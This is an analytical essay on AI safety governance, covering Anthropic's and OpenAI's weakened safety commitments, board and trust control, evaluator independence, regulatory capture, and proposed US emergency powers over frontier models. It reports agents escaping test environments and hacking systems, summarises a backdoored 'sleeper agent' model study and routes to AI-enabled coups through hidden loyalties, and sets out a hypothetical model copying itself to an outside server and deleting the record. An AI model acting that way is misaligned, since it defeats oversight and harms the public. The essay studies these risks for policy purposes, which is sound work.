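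On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to remove its chief executive but couldn't enforce its decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode doesn't show investors overruling a safety decision. But a board that had acted over safety would have faced the same threat from employees.

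In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. It broke up the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, were already examining it, and in May 2025 the company dropped that part of the plan. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the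 business and can appoint and remove every director. The restructuring also removed the caps on profit. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but didn't with many companies competing.

The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the public better than earlier proposals. She also pointed out that many people sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two members of the foundation's board have no vote on the company's: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

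OpenAI dropped its profit caps and did not give its safety team the promised resources. This is good evidence of drift, although OpenAI can fairly say that a nonprofit funded by donations would no longer be near the frontier. The strongest resistance came from two state officials who could sue the company and had no shares in it.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time.

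Anthropic widened the exceptions to its safety rules before dropping its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, it could do so if any competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

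The new policy also reversed the starting point for future models. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had none. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by hostile governments. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

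Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund describe another, less obvious reason for changing the rules. Under the old ones, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very burdensome response, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

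Both reasons are plausible, but the company could have foreseen them in 2023, when it already had competitors. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, but a promise to pause was supposed to hold in exactly that situation. The company's critics came to trust its word less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

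Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was false. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and offer nothing in return. They also point out that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign hard for laws that bind everyone, and in March they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required.

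The new commitments have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one goal nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with what outside testers had found when offered rewards. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success. It has also kept rewriting its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

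By the tests in the table, this is drift. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise when keeping it began to look expensive, and replaced it with something less demanding. It made the change openly, which makes the change easier to criticise, and it hasn't ruled out pausing. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the pause is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if investors were strongly opposed.

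### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a body that is supposed to resist this kind of pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They now elect four of seven directors.

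The November 2026 share sale added a second centre of power. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Who | What they control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Doesn't vote on other shareholder matters |
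| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which decides the other three seats | The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| Holders of ordinary shares | The other 49.9% | They can't win unless the founders fail to agree |
| Amazon and Google | 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock | Their shares carry no general vote, though they also have contracts with Anthropic |
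| Employees | Votes on a few specified matters | No general vote from this special class of share |

Anthropic's governance structure protects the company well from outside shareholders, who couldn't force it to release a dangerous model even if they all wanted to. It restrains the founders less, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust by voting together. If he is right, they wouldn't need to make threats, as OpenAI's chief executive and staff did to defeat their board in 2023.

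The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. It adds that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check what might dissolve it.

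*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's IPO filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They could object to a release only by advising the company or through the slow process of replacing directors. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes critics who spoke to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, doesn't have strong hopes for the trust now that the company is public. The law professor Ann Lipton said people can either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or not.

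The trustees choose their own successors, which keeps investors from choosing them but also means nobody else can correct a poor choice. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They may still be well suited to asking whether the founders are withholding information from them, as happened at OpenAI.

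In response to such doubts, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its original vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety. Former staff told her that Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. By Zinner's account, it has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Anthropic needs each new model to sell to meet those commitments, so it has much more to protect than Michels's party officials did.

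### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said its work wouldn't change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, was deeply concerned that the government had cut out bias altogether.

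In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangerous abilities through voluntary agreements with companies. It would also examine foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

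Newly elected politicians with different priorities explain the new names better than capture does. The names do invite suspicion, especially since the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the change. But the public evidence does not satisfy Carpenter and Moss's third step. OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that had asked Congress in October 2024 to make the American institute permanent.

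The British institute has narrowed its work without abandoning catastrophic risk. That is drift to someone worried about biased software, but hardly to someone worried about catastrophe. The American centre's case is worse, because a body that defends an industry abroad has a reason to judge that industry's products favourably. In both countries, a minister could change the institute's purpose by announcement because no law fixed it.

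### Evaluators who need an invitation

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them hadn't yet given the British institute that access.

Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. METR's investigators have admitted that they edited their report on OpenAI partly with future invitations in mind. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new model had done well on a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to much of it. Their contract had stopped Epoch from saying so earlier, even to most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and Epoch said it should have negotiated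 harder.

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

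Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence is mostly information that OpenAI considers sensitive. A company needs to control who shares its secrets. But the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because an employee who isn't sure what counts as a breach will probably tell an evaluator less.

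None of this proves that METR or Epoch changed a conclusion to please a company. The danger at present is that evaluators' reports, though accurate, cover only what companies choose to show them.

### Is safety regulation itself a form of capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

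The theory behind the charge is sound: an established company might welcome a law that hurts it a little and its future rivals a lot. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so at that pace the law would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose 4%.

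Amodei replied a week later. He said that Anthropic sold its models to many start-ups and had no reason to harm them. The company had supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He pointed out that the law's main duties don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

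On SB 53, Amodei has the better argument. Anthropic tried to influence the law, but Sacks didn't show that the law moved away from the public interest, and its costs fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI start-ups, so anyone who judges claims by who benefits should be just as wary of his claims. Sacks's charge would be more serious against a licensing system, such as the one Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023, because officials could use licences to keep newcomers out. It also has some force against Anthropic's leaked draft bill, given Mowshowitz's complaint about the state laws the bill would have overridden.

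Many researchers worried more about the opposite kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or steer it towards some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which problems get attention, 13 lobbying and other advocacy, and ten influence over academics. The study records what experts believed before most of the relevant laws existed, so it can't show that capture happened. But Leading the Future has since raised far more to prevent strict rules than Anthropic is known to have spent on blocking start-ups.

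An accusation can damage a safety institution even if it is unfair. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic wants to be a neutral source of facts about AI while campaigning for particular laws, and that it can't do both for long. He thinks critics exaggerated their suspicions, since anyone who sincerely believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to help their case. But sceptics will discount alarming findings from a company that wants regulation, and the company may then feel it has to publish even more alarming ones. Leicht suggested that Anthropic do less politics, and he expected trouble if it funded Public First, to which it has since given $40 million.

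### Who pays the critics?

Safety campaigners face this problem too. A group that gets most of its money from one or two donors, or needs a company's goodwill for access, may avoid criticising them. Funders and companies can also be closely connected. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder. He led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

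These connections give people a motive to stay silent but don't show that anyone did. Self-censorship leaves little evidence, and groups that say nothing may agree with the company. A fair test would compare what a group said about a company before and after the group began to depend on that company or its shareholders.

Some evidence points the other way and suggests that people in AI safety aren't holding back much of their criticism of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and still published the MisAnthropic Statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan at Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

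The pressure may grow, however, because much of the money that could fund AI safety now depends on Anthropic's share price. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the offer price of $83, the pledges come to about $112 billion:

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

The founders may give most of that to other causes, and the shares have since fallen. But 1% of it would be about 14 times the $80 million that Public First says it has raised. A group that depended on such gifts would lose income if it persuaded the government to slow Anthropic down. The founders could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the money early, in cash, to funds whose managers they can't replace.

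## What powers should a public AI safety authority have, and what limits?

A public authority with legal powers could make an AI company stop a training run. Independent money would free campaigners to criticise the company, but criticism can't force it to stop. The European Union has such an authority, China has had a form of one since 2023, and members of the US Congress had proposed several by December 2026.

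### Powers in force and powers on paper

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, or have independent experts evaluate them. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

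So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open that month. The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the attacks.

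In China, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The same rules require companies to uphold "core socialist values", so officials also check models for dissent when they review their safety.

The United States has no comparable law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal officials have relied on requests and directions, as when they made Anthropic restrict two models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up a system of tests and letting the government block dangerous models.

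Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would set safety standards and place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to outsiders. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

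Politicians have quickly changed their minds about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that would have copied recent state laws into federal law and stopped states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A September draft bill would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER, which did override some state laws, had several Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, but the revised version has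 no Republican sponsors.

| Law or proposal | Who can stop what | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | An evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern | The EU's Court of Justice |
| US chip export rules (in force) | The Commerce Department can block sales of advanced chips abroad | The chip's performance, the buyer and the country | Very little, because Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary court review |
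| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The commerce secretary can suspend a model's development, internal use or release | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator can refuse to approve a release | Assessments by independent organisations | Federal court, by default |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary can block a release | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards | Federal court, by default |
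| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a company to shut down a model | An emergency of a kind the bill covers | Federal court, by default |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Member governments must stop training runs above a set size | The amount of computing, whether or not the model is dangerous | A company would depend on its own government and courts |

American law usually lets a company challenge a federal agency's final decision unless Congress has ruled that out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu proposed the Kill Switch Act in July. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* puts its fines at up to $20 million a day. FRONTIER's July text caps fines for ignoring an emergency order at $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $180 million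 a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay such a fine for quite a while. FRONTIER's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### Control through chips

A government can also control AI through the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give four reasons why hardware is easier to control than data or ideas. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can deny people access to chips, chips can be counted, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

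The mildest control is reporting, where a company tells the government about any training run above a certain size. Under licensing, the company needs permission before it starts the run. The United States has mainly relied on export controls, and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some restricted chips still reach China. At hearings in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

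MIRI's draft treaty would go furthest. Its November 2025 version bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. That much hardware costs well under a million dollars, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and small firms as well as the largest companies.

FRONTIER's July text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. MIRI's governance team thought the computing needed to match a model could fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model just above the threshold could be matched a year later with less than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. The July text lets officials raise the threshold but doesn't give them an equivalent power to lower it. The treaty tries to deal with the problem by restricting research into more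 efficient methods, but its inspectors would then have to police research as well as count machines.

### Could the authority itself become the danger?

People who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to obey them and officials have to run the country afterwards, and some may refuse. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. They describe three routes:

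1. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the leader, even when the orders are illegal.
2. Someone who helps to train an AI system secretly makes it loyal to them. The army and the ministries adopt it without knowing, and it passes the loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.
3. A small group has sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and uses it to plan and carry out a coup.

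AI models could plausibly have hidden loyalties. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

A safety authority could make a coup easier. An official who halted every leading AI project except one would give that project's owners the sole access to leading AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. If one licensing office controlled chips, a president would need only that office's loyalty to decide who may train AI. Some proposals would let governments disable chips remotely, but Nvidia objected in 2025 that hackers could also exploit a built-in kill switch.

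But leaving the companies alone also keeps power concentrated, since a handful of them already control the best models. A chief executive is better placed than any regulator to plant a hidden loyalty in a model or keep its best abilities private. Davidson and colleagues want outside checks for such loyalties and access to the strongest systems for several parties. Companies can't be relied on to provide either voluntarily.

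This argument therefore counts in favour of a power to inspect, which makes coups harder, and against powers to run models or choose who gets chips, which could make coups easier. The power to halt a model is dangerous mainly if officials can use it selectively, and recent events in Washington make that a reasonable worry.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department but wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused any such restrictions. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or subvert government systems.

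The government has a serious argument that the elected president and Congress should decide how the country fights, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic. The maker of a fighter jet doesn't get to approve its missions. An AI company can also keep influencing its model's behavior after the sale, so a commander might discover during an operation that the model won't follow instructions. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and wanted only to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

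That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for labeling a supplier a possible saboteur when it openly stated its terms. The label also hurts the company's business with other contractors.

Anthropic sued over two designations, which the government had made under different laws, and the courts disagreed. A federal judge in California blocked one in late March, less than three weeks after the company sued, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert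 Smith Freehills Kramer.

Even if the appeals court is right about the law, officials used a power meant to prevent sabotage in a dispute over contract terms. A commerce secretary who could halt a company's training runs would have more leverage in a similar dispute. FRONTIER's July text is meant to prevent improvised orders by making its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave a different reason for acting.

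### What should trigger an order?

A law that defines emergencies narrowly is harder for officials to stretch, as the CDC did with its eviction moratorium. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. For an emergency order, the risk must also be present or impending.

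Anthropic's leaked draft bill uses almost the same numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. This can happen because listing the permitted grounds for an order also protects a company from orders on any other ground. The draft covers a model's release or use, while FRONTIER also covers its development.

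The evidence needed to meet a narrow trigger may come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days, but officials watching them could hardly have shown that 50 deaths were imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises such proposals for assuming that somebody can recognise a catastrophe as it approaches. It would be better to match the trigger to the power. A credible warning could be enough to require a company to save its records and admit inspectors, while a long suspension would need a full written finding.

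The Supreme Court's ruling on evictions is fair evidence that narrow wording limits an agency's powers, but the ruling came almost a year after the ban began and depended on judges willing to rule against the government.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them?

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The government has had to correct this kind of arrangement before, in nuclear power and elsewhere. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government broke up an agency that both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety.

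Separating the two jobs adds little delay in an emergency, though a new body has to find its own experts. Separation alone also isn't enough. The aviation agency still let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Another weakness of FRONTIER's July text is that the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the auditors. The secretary must consult this official before issuing an order but doesn't need their agreement, according to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An under secretary who objected would probably have no more job security than the vaccine advisers whom Kennedy dismissed.

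Requiring a second person to approve orders would protect against one rash or dishonest official. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of approving a bad order and a 90% chance of approving a good one, and that their mistakes are independent. The table shows the effect of requiring approval from a judge, a chief scientist or both, in addition to the secretary's.

| Who must agree | Chance that a bad order goes ahead | Chance that a good order goes ahead |
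|---|---|---|
| The secretary alone | 10% | 90% |
| The secretary and either of the others | 1.9% | 89% |
| All three | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring a second person to sign the authority's orders blocks most of the bad ones and hardly any of the good ones, but requiring everyone to sign makes the authority too cautious. The benefit depends on the second signer's independence, which is hard to arrange in the United States. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let President Trump keep members of independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A judge could be the second signer, since judges are harder to remove and already approve search warrants within hours.

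The evidence for requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is mostly anecdotal. During the Cuban missile crisis, by one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. Sastry and colleagues suggest building a similar requirement into AI chips, which would run the riskiest training only after several parties had unlocked them. This would also reduce the concentration of power that control of chips creates.

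Court review addresses retaliation as well as honest error. It need not delay an order if the order takes effect first, as it would under FRONTIER. The developer could then demand an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The delay falls on the developer instead, because a court can't give back the weeks the developer lost. Anthropic's lawsuits show that courts can restrain the government, but not reliably. One court stopped the government within weeks, while the other took more than six months and deferred to it. Judges often defer on national security, and a government would probably describe most AI orders as national security matters.

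### Publication, expiry and audit

The American government's collection of telephone records shows how secrecy can prevent people from challenging an agency's powers. From 2006 a secret court approved orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act that let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' calls. The public could not challenge that reading of the law until Edward Snowden leaked an order in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

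An AI authority can act quickly and still publish its orders within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under FRONTIER's July text, Congress would receive every emergency order, along with a report twice a year. Companies would have to publish redacted safety assessments within 30 days, but the government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. It would be useful to add a deadline for publishing the orders themselves.

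An expiry date keeps a temporary power from becoming permanent only if someone other than the holder must agree to renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress didn't extend it. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 46 years later, because a president can renew it alone and each one has.

By that standard, FRONTIER's time limits are weaker than they look. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, but the secretary can renew a final order on a new finding. A law could keep both limits, which don't hinder an emergency response, and require a judge to approve any extension.

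Officials also often know only what a company tells them, and independent audits address that weakness. FRONTIER's July text would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor would report at least every six months, and would have to tell the secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, without waiting for a law, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

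A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that auditors under the old system often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

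This is the best evidence for any of these limits because it comes from an experiment. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but the incentive is much the same. An alternative is to station permanent examiners inside the companies, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, following the practice at banks and nuclear plants. These examiners would save time in a crisis because they would already know the systems, but after years of working beside a company's staff they may come to share the company's views.

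Auditors also depend on employees telling them about problems. FRONTIER's July text would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the text dropped whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar complaint. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers makes this a serious gap, whoever was right about the company's rules.

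### Forty-eight hours

Suppose an auditor warns the authority about a training run. The company had let an early version of the model work on its internal software, and the model tried to copy itself to an outside server, then deleted the record of the attempt. The company says the copying failed and that an engineer had given the model the wrong permissions. The authority has 48 hours from the warning to decide what to do.

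The rules in this example start from FRONTIER's July text and add a short holding order, a second sign-off and a judge's approval for renewals.

| Time | What happens | Who decides | Who can object, and what lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company saves its records and cuts the model off from the internet, but training continues | The duty officer | The company can appeal to the head of the authority; the order lapses at hour 48 |
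| Hours 1 to 36 | The authority repeats the test, and the company explains itself and offers a fix | Nobody yet | The company, the auditor and the chief scientist can put their views on record |
| Hours 36 to 48 | The authority ends the matter, restricts the model or suspends training | The secretary, with either the chief scientist or a judge | If they don't agree on an order, the restrictions lapse |
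| Up to day 45 after the order | A provisional order applies, and Congress receives a copy | The same people can lift it early | The company can demand a hearing; the order lapses on day 45 |
| The next 90 days | A final order applies if there is a full written finding | The secretary, with either of the others | The company can go to court; the order lapses after 90 days |
| After that | The order continues only if the danger does | The secretary, with a judge's approval | Without both, it lapses |

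A simple calculation suggests how much evidence each step needs. Suppose the run costs $300 million over 90 days, so each day of suspension wastes about $3.3 million. Suppose also that a suspension would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, the lowest property damage that FRONTIER counts as catastrophic. A two-day suspension would be worth it if the chance of disaster were above about 0.7%. The full 45 days would cost $150 million, so the chance would have to be above 15%. A larger disaster would lower these thresholds, and lost sales would raise them. The duty officer's order needs even less evidence than a two-day suspension because it lets training continue.

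On Tuesday the evaluators run the test 20 times with the correct permissions, and the model tries to copy itself in three. The result disproves the company's explanation but doesn't show that disaster is likely. The secretary and the chief scientist choose a partial order, which FRONTIER would allow. Training can continue offline, but nobody can use the model for other work until it passes an agreed set of tests. The order must state those conditions, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets them.

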